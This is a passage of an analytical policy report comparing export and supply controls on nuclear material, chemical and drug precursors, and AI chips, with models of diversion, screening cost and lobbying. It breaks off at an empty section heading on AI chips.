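# How the size of lawful demand affects whether supply controls last

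## What supply controls are and why lawful demand matters to them

A supply control is a rule that limits who may obtain an input to a weapon or dangerous capability, and that applies before any harmful use. Governments apply such rules to enriched uranium and plutonium, to chemicals that go into nerve agents, illegal drugs and explosives, and, since 2022, to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. They control the input because it is usually easier to see and count than the knowledge or intentions of whoever might misuse it. But most of the people who want these inputs want them for lawful purposes. Power companies buy enriched uranium. Plastics makers buy phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Cloud companies use the same AI chips in their data centres that the United States has barred from China.

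Lawful demand is the quantity of a controlled input that permitted buyers want for permitted uses. Illicit demand is the quantity that people want in breach of the control, even if they intend to use it for ordinary commerce in their own country. Diversion is the movement of an input from a lawful channel to a forbidden buyer or use. A durable control stays in force, stays funded and keeps denying meaningful quantities of the input as governments and markets change. A control is not durable if it remains law while smugglers supply anyone who asks, or if it is strict but the next government drops it.

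### Nuclear material, chemicals and AI chips

The nuclear regime rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that join it without nuclear weapons accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory. Article III also bars sellers from exporting nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, without those safeguards. Two groups of supplier states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each keep a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards in the receiving country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also keeps a list of dual-use goods, meaning equipment and materials with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear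 Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it, in effect, as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of building a bomb can't be ruled out. The value is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope, and for uranium below 20 percent it is 75 kilograms of the isotope. These figures allow for losses in turning the material into weapon parts. The glossary also counts removing material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so a state that cannot say where its plutonium went has a problem even if nobody has found a bomb.

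Chemical controls have to operate alongside much larger industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but leaves most of the chemicals used to make them on sale. Its schedules are lists that sort chemicals by risk and lawful use and set the duties for each group. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other substances with almost no lawful market, while Schedule 3 holds chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visits declared plants and can also carry out challenge inspections when one member accuses another. Precursors are the chemicals from which a weapon agent, drug or explosive is made. A 1988 United Nations convention lists precursors for drugs and asks governments to watch the trade in them.

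In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rule a year later, and several allies that make chips or chipmaking machines have joined in. These chip controls have no treaty or inspectorate, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls them the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime".

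Each generation of chips is faster than the last, so a count of chips alone is misleading. Analysts convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled into China in 2025, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, because about half of the chips were newer models.

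A significant quantity of plutonium is eight kilograms, which may be enough for a bomb, but there is no agreed number of H100-equivalents that makes an AI programme dangerous. Any such number would be hard to keep fixed, because *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires.

### Why a large market might weaken a control

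This report tests the claim that a large lawful market makes a control more expensive, weakens support for it and makes diversion easier to hide. Costs rise because officials and sellers must check more transactions, nearly all of them innocent. Support weakens because more firms face paperwork and delays, and firms with large sales can afford to lobby. Diversion is easier to hide because the same amount of missing material is a smaller fraction of a larger flow. If the flow is large enough, the missing amount is smaller than the ordinary errors in the accounts.

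US law already treats goods with commercial buyers differently. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) distinguishes goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, which suppliers control to carry out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department controls under rules that explicitly balance economic and security interests. So once an item has a commercial market, economic interests become part of the legal test. This partly supports the political part of the claim, although a control that weighs commerce could still be strict.

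Large lawful demand may also help supply controls, because it gives a supplier more to offer in return for good behaviour. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import the best AI chips only if they accepted inspections of their AI development. The offer is attractive because many countries want the chips and, as he notes, cannot stockpile them. Chips fall behind within a few years, so buyers must keep buying new ones. By contrast, a supplier of a niche material that three laboratories need has very little to bargain with.

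### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Several authors compare AI chips to older controlled inputs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say the primary goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they list fissile material and chemical precursors as the precedents. They want sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. They expect officials to be able to track chips this way "without stalling legitimate commerce" because the procedure relies on existing agencies and frameworks. That is a good reason to think a licensing system could start quickly, but much weaker evidence of what the system would cost to run once sales had grown tenfold.

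Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) draw the analogy more carefully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare a single chip to a centrifuge, rather than to uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because the chip is where the processing happens. They also concede that demand differs, since enriched uranium has a fairly short list of possible uses and a capable AI model has a very long one. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium can expect it to have one of a handful of purposes, whereas someone who finds ten thousand AI chips in a warehouse in Malaysia learns almost nothing about their purpose from their presence alone.

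Belfield's answer is to keep the control narrow. He and his co-authors estimated that the chips in question are under 1 percent of all high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. These shares indicate how many chip buyers the control leaves alone, which matters for its support. But a tiny share of the chip market can still be an enormous business, and this one may be far larger than anything nuclear inspectors have had to oversee. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of newly sold AI chips has been doubling about every nine months.

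### Size, ratio and sufficiency share

Talk of "large markets" tends to run together three quantities. Write *L* for the lawful demand in a year, *D* for the illicit demand in the same year and unit, and *Q* for the quantity that would defeat the control's purpose. Then:

- absolute size = *L*
- lawful-to-illicit ratio = *L* / *D*
- sufficiency share = *Q* / *L*, where *L* is the lawful flow from which someone could take the material

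In an invented case, a country's civil plants handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a bomb-maker wants 16 kilograms, or two significant quantities. The ratio of lawful to illicit demand is 500 to 1. If one bomb is enough to defeat the control, the sufficiency share is 8 in 8,000, or 0.1 percent. If the industry grows tenfold and the bomb-maker still wants 16 kilograms, the ratio rises to 5,000 to 1 and the sufficiency share falls to 0.01 percent, so the accountants must notice one part in ten thousand going missing. Market size, ratio and sufficiency share all change together here, which is probably why people confuse them. But if the original market stays at 8,000 kilograms and the bomb-maker wants 1,600, only the ratio changes, falling to 5 to 1. The sufficiency share is still 0.1 percent because one bomb still takes 8 kilograms.

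Chips look more like that last case. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. By the central estimate, the rest of the world's stock was about 32 times the smuggled amount. The ratio of lawful to illicit demand must have been lower, since Chinese buyers surely wanted more chips than they got.

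Whether 660,000 was enough to defeat the control depends on the control's purpose, so disputes over whether the chip controls "work" are often disputes about *Q*. xAI, a leading American AI company, had about that much at the time, according to Epoch AI. If the purpose is to stop China from equipping one comparable laboratory, the sufficiency share was around 3 percent and smugglers may already have met it. The share is larger if the purpose is only to keep China's total well behind America's, and in that case the control may have held.

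The three quantities also matter to different parts of the claim. Absolute size drives the cost of checking, and the sufficiency share determines how easily someone can hide a harmful diversion in the accounts. The ratio matters most for political support, which a low ratio may damage more than a high one, because sellers lose more revenue when forbidden buyers make up more of the market. Fuel companies lose almost nothing by refusing to supply bomb-makers, but chip companies can lose a lot. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy earlier US rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025.

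### How the rule defines illicit demand

A bomb-maker needs only a small amount of fissile material, and physics more or less fixes that amount. Even a state that wants an arsenal measures its need in multiples of 8 or 25 kilograms, and changes in export law do not affect it. By contrast, a barred country's demand for AI chips comes mostly from companies that want to sell software and cloud services. This demand grows with their business, and it shifts between lawful and illicit whenever the US government changes its export rules.

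The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, though neither the chip nor its buyers had changed. The Chinese government then restricted imports itself. In January 2026 BIS opened the way to case-by-case exports of the more powerful H200. By then Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, against an Nvidia inventory of 700,000, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A rule can also create illicit demand in friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have capped imports by countries "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" at roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A Swiss order beyond the cap would have been illicit without a special licence.

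The ratio of lawful to illicit demand is partly a policy choice, because officials can raise it by permitting more uses. It also depends on whom the control is meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. The ratio would be very large if the control only had to stop terrorists, but it cannot be if the control must also stop China, the world's second-largest economy.

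Drug precursors fall between bombs and chips. Traffickers want them in commercial amounts that rise and fall with drug sales, but trafficking is a crime at home as well as abroad. By contrast, selling US-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so American investigators cannot count on the local police for help.

### Other explanations for lasting controls

The size of lawful demand may matter less than other features of these markets, such as how few producers they have. Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, compared with a single company at some steps of the chip supply chain. (Belfield gives the same range, but both take it from one 2019 source, and it counts makers of dual-use goods, not enrichers of uranium.) If controls last because production is concentrated, chip controls could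 outlast nuclear ones despite the huge market for chips. They would also weaken as rivals built their own factories, which is why Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the present concentration as a closing window.

Goods also differ in how easily they can be traced. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a port, and inspectors can match a sample to its history. Chips give off no such radiation, but each one can carry a serial number. Solvent gives off none either, and a serial number can't track it once someone has poured it into another drum.

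A control on one source also achieves little if the barred buyer can turn to a substitute. For chips the obvious alternative is Huawei. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025, with that share falling afterward, even on generous assumptions. That gap could help chip controls last whatever the size of the lawful market. But overly strict controls can narrow the gap. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which they speed up the development of the rival's own industry.

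States seeking illicit nuclear material have preferred to produce it in secret rather than divert it from lawful use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, while Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. Safeguards may have deterred diversion, or building in secret may have looked easier. Either way, the nuclear record contains few direct tests of whether a large lawful flow can hide a theft.

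The final rival explanation is that some controls last because governments agree on what to forbid. Almost all governments accept that no more countries should acquire nuclear weapons, and almost all outlaw chemical weapons. The chip controls rest on a view that the United States and a few allies hold and the main target rejects.

The three regimes differ in several of these features at once. Fissile material has a small market, but it is also radioactive and subject to a ban that most of the world supports. AI chips have a large market, a contested ban and no radiation, but fewer producers at the critical steps. Simply ranking the regimes by market size would therefore attribute effects to size that may have other causes. Better evidence has to come from changes in lawful demand within a single regime, while the producers, the physics and the treaty stay roughly the same.

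## Models of diversion, screening, cost and political support

Officials can look for diversion by checking that all recorded stock is still there or that each buyer is who he claims to be. Growth in lawful demand makes both checks harder, for different reasons, and changes who stands to gain from lobbying against the control.

### Hiding a fixed quantity in a growing flow

The sufficiency share, *s*, is the harmful quantity *Q* divided by the lawful flow *L*. If *Q* stays fixed, *s* halves whenever *L* doubles. If the ordinary error in the accounts is a share *e* of the flow, the error amounts to *eL*. A theft of *Q* then stands out only if *Q* is greater than *eL*, or equivalently, if *s* is greater than *e*.

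Suppose that diverting 20 tonnes of a solvent would be enough to defeat the control on it. Evaporation, spillage and imperfect meters leave the industry's records off by 1 percent.

- At a flow of 1,000 tonnes a year, *s* is 2 percent and the ordinary error is 10 tonnes. The theft is twice the error, so an accountant should notice it.
- At 10,000 tonnes a year, *s* is 0.2 percent and the error is 100 tonnes. The theft is a fifth of the error and disappears into it.

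The crossover comes at *Q* / *e*, or 2,000 tonnes a year.

This assumes that the error grows in proportion to the flow, as it does if every scale reads 1 percent low. Random errors partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of batches. Tenfold growth would then raise the error from 10 tonnes to about 32, and the crossover would come at 4,000 tonnes instead of 2,000, so growth would still help the thief, but less. Nuclear plants that handle material in bulk have both kinds of measurement error.

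*L* is the flow through whichever set of books would show the loss, which is not always the whole national market. If fifty plants handle 200 tonnes each, a thief who takes 20 tonnes from one of them has taken a tenth of its flow. He could instead take 400 kilograms from each plant, but he would need help at all fifty. So a market that grows by adding plants is easier to police than one that grows by building bigger plants.

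AI chips don't fit the model's assumptions in two ways. An owner can count them, so *e* can be close to zero. And *Q* may not be fixed, because a laboratory that wants to match the leading American companies needs more computing capacity each year. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If the laboratory's requirement grows at the same rate, *s* doesn't fall.

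### Screening orders when few are illicit

Suppose officials check orders rather than stocks. Each check costs $10, and the checks catch 90 percent of illicit orders and wrongly flag 1 percent of lawful ones. The table shows the results for a large market and a small one, each with 100 illicit orders.

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Illicit orders | 100 | 100 |
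| True alarms | 90% of 100 = 90 | 90% of 100 = 90 |
| False alarms | 1% of 999,900 = 9,999 | 1% of 900 = 9 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 / 10,089 = 0.9% | 90 / 99 = 91% |
| Cost of checking | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per illicit order stopped | about $111,000 | $111 |

Stopping an illicit order costs a thousand times as much in the large market, even though the check is equally accurate in both. Computer security has the same problem, because hackers are a tiny fraction of the people using a network. Axelsson concludes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits how well intrusion detection systems work. In the large market, catching 99 percent of illicit orders instead of 90 would barely improve the figures, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the share of correct alarms to about 8 percent.

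The cost of stopping each illicit order depends on the ratio of lawful to illicit orders, not on the volume of lawful orders alone. If both kinds of order grew a thousandfold, the total cost would too, but the cost per illicit order stopped would stay the same.

The $10 cost of a check excludes investigating any alarm it raises. If each investigation costs $1,000, the cost per stop rises to about $223,000 in the large market and $1,211 in the small one. Investigators may also start to ignore alarms. A University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, warns that frequent false alarms lead people to disable or ignore a system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

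A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If officials put the 10,089 flagged orders through another check that is just as accurate, 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the false ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. But this works only if the errors in the two checks are independent, and a smuggler whose forged papers pass one check will often pass the other.

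Whether screening a large market is worth $111,000 per stop depends on what is stopped, since that is very little to pay for stopping a bomb's worth of plutonium and far too much for one drum of solvent. The figure also leaves out deterrence. A control so good that nobody tried to evade it would catch nobody, so its cost per stop would be infinite. A lawful buyer is no worse off in the large market than in the small one, because in both the check costs $10 an order and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100.

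### Ways to avoid screening everyone

When only a few companies make or distribute an input, officials can watch those companies instead of every user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that AI chips pass through only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. But these distributors rarely sell to the final customer, selling instead to a diffuse network of smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it is not feasible to follow every chip's paper trail through that network. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips, although US rules require them to ask about warning signs. Having few producers therefore makes the first sale easy to watch, but most smuggling happens after that sale.

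Serial numbers let inspectors check for missing chips further down the supply chain. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspectors picking a random sample of identifiers from a site's declared stock and asking to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, a sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 1 percent are missing, a sample of about 300 gives a 95 percent chance of detection, whether the declared stock is 100,000 chips or a million. Belfield argues similarly that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that the gap would be large.

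The sufficiency share matters again, though, if the missing quantity is fixed. A thousand chips are 1 percent of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1 percent of a million, so inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips instead of 300. Their work grows in proportion to the stock, and so, presumably, does the stock's revenue. The burden on owners also looks small. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. They cite a supercomputing centre that already replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 chips a year because of faults, which is more than the 0.3 percent needed for a sample of 300 in 100,000.

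Serial-number checks only work if the number belongs to the chip being inspected. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, after shipping the real machines to China. Inspectors can guard against this by switching a machine on and having the chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

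The same key allows a cheaper check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A chip in China can't answer a server in Singapore as fast as a chip in Singapore can. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. These costs are nearly fixed, so the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year with one million chips, and $0.25 to $1.25 with ten million. This is a serious objection to the screening model, which assumes a cost of $10 per order however many orders there are. But false alarms still increase with the number of chips, and someone has to investigate them. The method also can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and a smuggler with very fast connections may be able to make a chip seem closer than it is.

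A rich industry can pay for all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald favour independent auditors accredited by BIS, because that would need few extra government staff. No such accreditation exists yet, and an auditor who depends on the seller for work has some reason not to check thoroughly.

Illicit orders may also be large enough to notice. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that smuggled lots range from a handful of chips to shipments of 10,000. If all 100 illicit orders in the earlier example of a million orders are among the 2,000 largest, officials who check only those 2,000 get 90 true alarms and 19 false ones. Each illicit order they stop then costs $222, compared with $111,000 if they check every order.

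A smuggler's obvious response is to split his orders. If he replaces each illicit order with fifty small ones, officials must again check the whole market, and the cost of stopping the same quantity returns to about $112,000. However, there are now 5,000 illicit orders to find, and about 31 percent of alarms are correct. Investigators who follow up one small order may also find the other forty-nine. Splitting helps the smuggler most when officials cannot tell that fifty shell companies have the same owner.

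### Why opponents organise and supporters do not

The economist Olson (1965) concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. For example, a rule might cost one company $1 billion in profit and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public's $3 billion gain would exceed the company's loss. Yet a $10 million lobbying campaign would pay off for the company if it raised the chance of killing the rule by more than one percentage point. A citizen who gave $5 to defend the rule would barely change the odds, and would get the $10 benefit even without giving if the rule survived.

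Small groups can organise to lobby for a shared interest, and Mancur Olson thought this explained why business lobbies so well. Most industries contain only a few firms, and each gains enough from a favourable law to pay for some of the lobbying. A single large firm with its own stake in a rule is a "group of one" and has nobody to free-ride on.

On this theory, the strength of opposition depends less on the size of the market than on the number of firms and how much each stands to lose. Ten thousand small sellers who together stood to lose $10 billion might do very little, while a single seller who stood to lose the same amount would hire lobbyists. This complicates the idea that concentrated production helps controls last. When there are few producers, officials have fewer firms to watch, but those firms are also better at fighting the control.

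Nvidia is close to being an interest group with one member. Its lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Part of the increase may simply reflect the company's growth. In December 2025, Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that the White House also lobbied against the measure, so Nvidia's lobbying may not fully explain the outcome.

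The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), turned this logic into a classification. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, sets out its four types:

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

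Supply controls are mostly a case of entrepreneurial politics. Their cost falls on identifiable sellers, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of some disaster. They need an entrepreneur, usually a politician or campaigner, to rouse people who would not have organised by themselves.

Wilson's types help to explain why diffuse interests sometimes win, which Olson's theory alone does not. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes the theory's corollary that people who want clean air should be systematically underrepresented, because each gains a little and a few companies pay a lot. Yet when DeLong was writing, the United States had just had fifteen years of what he calls explosive growth in environmental, safety and consumer regulation.

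Supporters of export controls often win after a scandal. In November 2026 Nvidia came under scrutiny over its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors of three chip-control bills citing the affair as a reason to pass them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had approved adding all three to the defence package, which still had to pass. A year earlier, Nvidia had helped to strip a similar measure from the same annual bill.

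A control that relies on a scandal for support is unlikely to last, because companies keep paying attention after the public stops. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Culpepper*, an interview with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, uses his phrase "quiet politics" for the areas that organised business dominates when the public isn't paying attention. We should expect entrepreneurial controls to tighten in bursts and loosen gradually, through exemptions and small budgets. A law that is hard to change can slow the loosening. One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, this could make it harder for later administrations to relax the rules.

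### Why companies sometimes support controls

Large lawful demand can create supporters for a control as long as the goods are scarce. Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. All three need large numbers of chips, and the act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. This concentrated benefit moves the dispute from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics, with money on both sides. In the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia spent $2.2 million on lobbying and Anthropic $2.1 million, and both lobbied on export controls, among other subjects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. If chips became plentiful, priority access would no longer give American buyers a reason to support such controls.

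A seller may also support a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. Rules that impose fixed costs do this to smaller competitors. If every chipmaker had to run its own location servers at $12.5 million a year, a company with ten million chips in use would pay $1.25 per chip, and a newcomer with ten thousand would pay $1,250. No chip company has given this as its reason for accepting tracking, but a dominant seller has less to fear from compliance costs than its public complaints suggest.

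Nvidia's recent behaviour is a fair test of the third motive, reputation. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". His account appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking tool. Nvidia also signalled that it was open to limits on exports to American adversaries.

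The timing of Nvidia's change of position fits the scandal better than the other possible explanation, that the company had less left to lose. The Standard notes that Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were already near zero by August 2026. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reports that in September the company was still pressing the Trump administration to get the chip provisions dropped from the defence bill.

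The objection to Olson and Wilson is sound, but it probably supports narrower rules than campaigners want. A company protecting its reputation has reason to prefer a control that it designs and runs. Nvidia's announcement covers only some overseas providers, and the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require can show where a chip has gone without disabling it. Such a measure may last a long time because it costs the seller little.

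### Predictions for the three markets

| Market | Accounts | Screening | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | A bomb's worth is a large share of a small flow, but the share falls as plants grow | Few orders, so officials can follow up most alarms | Sellers lose little by refusing bomb-makers, so opposition is weak |
| Chemicals | Small harmful quantities vanish in bulk flows | Nearly all alarms are false unless officials exempt small or low-risk orders | Little opposition to a ban on weapons, more to paperwork for routine trade |
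| AI chips | Serial numbers make counting exact, and the harmful quantity may grow with the market | Many orders, but also a large illicit share | A dominant seller with much to lose resists, and some domestic buyers take the other side |

If lawful chip orders outnumbered illicit ones 32 to 1, the ratio Epoch AI's central estimate gives for stocks of computing capacity, a million orders would include about 30,300 illicit ones. The $10 check would produce roughly 27,300 true alarms and 9,700 false ones, at a cost of about $370 per illicit order stopped. This is only a rough guide, because orders vary greatly in size. A 90 percent catch rate is also very optimistic when smugglers buy through shell companies, but even if the check caught only 10 percent of illicit orders, about one alarm in four would be correct. On these numbers, the main problem in screening chips is that false buyers look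 like real ones, and the large number of honest buyers is a secondary problem.

Illicit demand therefore has opposite effects in the screening and political models. When it is tiny beside lawful demand, almost every alarm is false, but sellers lose very little by obeying the rule. Once illicit demand is large, alarms are often right, but obeying the rule costs sellers a great deal. The problem should be false alarms for chemicals and the cost to sellers for AI chips. If so, a chemical control is more likely to remain law while small quantities leak through it, and a government is more likely to loosen a chip control that it could have enforced.

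## Market figures for uranium, plutonium, chemicals and AI chips

The screening model predicts that nearly all alarms will be false when lawful demand is thousands of times larger than illicit demand. The ratio is roughly that high for acetic anhydride, the main chemical used to turn morphine into heroin. For AI chips it is closer to 27 to 1, although the chip market is far larger. The ratio is harder to estimate for nuclear material because governments declare how much they hold rather than how much their plants use in a year.

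A stock is the amount someone holds on a given date, and a flow is the amount they make or sell over a year. Mixing the two gives misleading results. For instance, dividing one year's chip smuggling by all the chips ever sold would make the smuggling look smaller than it was.

### Nuclear material

At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that had never been in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from used fuel). These estimates come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The totals include military material, so they don't measure the size of the civilian market.

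Several governments report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), Britain stores 140.9 tonnes, including 24.1 tonnes that is foreign-owned, mainly by Japan. Russia reported 66.1 tonnes. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as one significant quantity, so Britain's store contains about 17,600 of them. Britain's total is published only to the nearest 100 kilograms, which is more than twelve significant quantities.

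Russia's declared stock of civilian plutonium grew by 1.2 tonnes in 2024, but this net change doesn't show how much plutonium was separated or used that year. A country that separated 3 tonnes and turned 1.8 tonnes into fuel would report the same increase. China has not declared its civilian stock for any year since 2016, when it reported 40.9 kilograms.

Civilian HEU stocks are much smaller. Germany declared 0.42 tonnes in research reactors. The IAEA counts only the uranium-235, which would be between 84 kilograms (at 20 percent enrichment) and 390 kilograms (at 93 percent). One significant quantity is therefore between 6 and 30 percent of the German stock, and its absence would be hard to miss. Some civilian HEU also still moves between countries. IPFM (2026) cites an industry source who says the second unit of a Chinese reactor project is running on Russian HEU fuel, though nobody has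 publicly reported the delivery or its size.

Ordinary power reactors use low-enriched fuel, typically 4 or 5 percent uranium-235. At that enrichment, a significant quantity (75 kilograms of uranium-235) is contained in 1.5 to 1.9 tonnes of uranium. A bomb-maker would have to move that much uranium and then enrich it further.

Fissile material has few buyers, but one country's plutonium stockpile contains enough for thousands of bombs, so it's a little misleading to call the market small.

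### Chemicals for heroin and methamphetamine

Drug precursors have the best trade records of these inputs, because exporting governments notify importing governments of shipments through a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties. INCB reports that the system covered nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024.

Manufacturers use acetic anhydride to make products including cellulose acetate, dyes and brake fluid. INCB's *Precursors* (2025) reports 2,239 notices of planned exports, totalling about 0.8 billion litres, in the year to November 2024, from 28 exporting countries and territories to 88 importing ones. The total excludes domestic sales and may include shipments that were later cancelled.

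Heroin makers need far less acetic anhydride than lawful industry. INCB estimates that Afghanistan's 2023 opium harvest would have required between 12,000 and 67,000 litres. Myanmar probably produced between 64 and 160 tonnes of heroin that year, which would have required another 32,000 to 280,000 litres if it was about as pure as Afghan export heroin. On these estimates, lawful demand is between 2,300 and 18,000 times the two countries' combined illicit demand. Counting heroin made elsewhere and the acetic anhydride used to make methamphetamine would lower this ratio.

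The ratio can change quickly without growth in the lawful market. A year earlier, planned trade was 1.2 billion litres, and INCB estimated that the 2022 Afghan harvest would require between 240,000 and 725,000 litres. Counting only Afghan demand, the ratio was between 1,700 and 5,000. After the Taliban banned opium growing, the harvest fell by 95 percent and the ratio rose to between 12,000 and 67,000, even though lawful trade fell by about a third.

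Pseudoephedrine and the closely related ephedrine are used to make both cold medicines and methamphetamine. In the year to November 2024, INCB counted planned shipments of almost 1,700 tonnes of pseudoephedrine and 102 tonnes of ephedrine, from 44 countries and territories to 179. Illicit demand is much less certain. Authorities seized just over 15 tonnes of the two chemicals in 2023, and traffickers must have wanted at least that much, so the ratio of cross-border trade to illicit demand was at most about 120. The ratio could be far lower, because seizures depend on police effort and six countries made nearly 95 percent of them. Traffickers also use other chemicals, which made up about a third of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024, according to UNODC, the UN drugs and crime office.

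The lawful figures may be inflated as well. Romania told INCB that it needed 1 tonne of raw ephedrine in 2021 and over 8 tonnes in 2022. It cut the figure to zero after police broke up a methamphetamine ring that a Romanian drug company had supplied. INCB suspects that this company accounted for the increase. If so, some of the demand that Romania reported as lawful was illicit.

### AI chips

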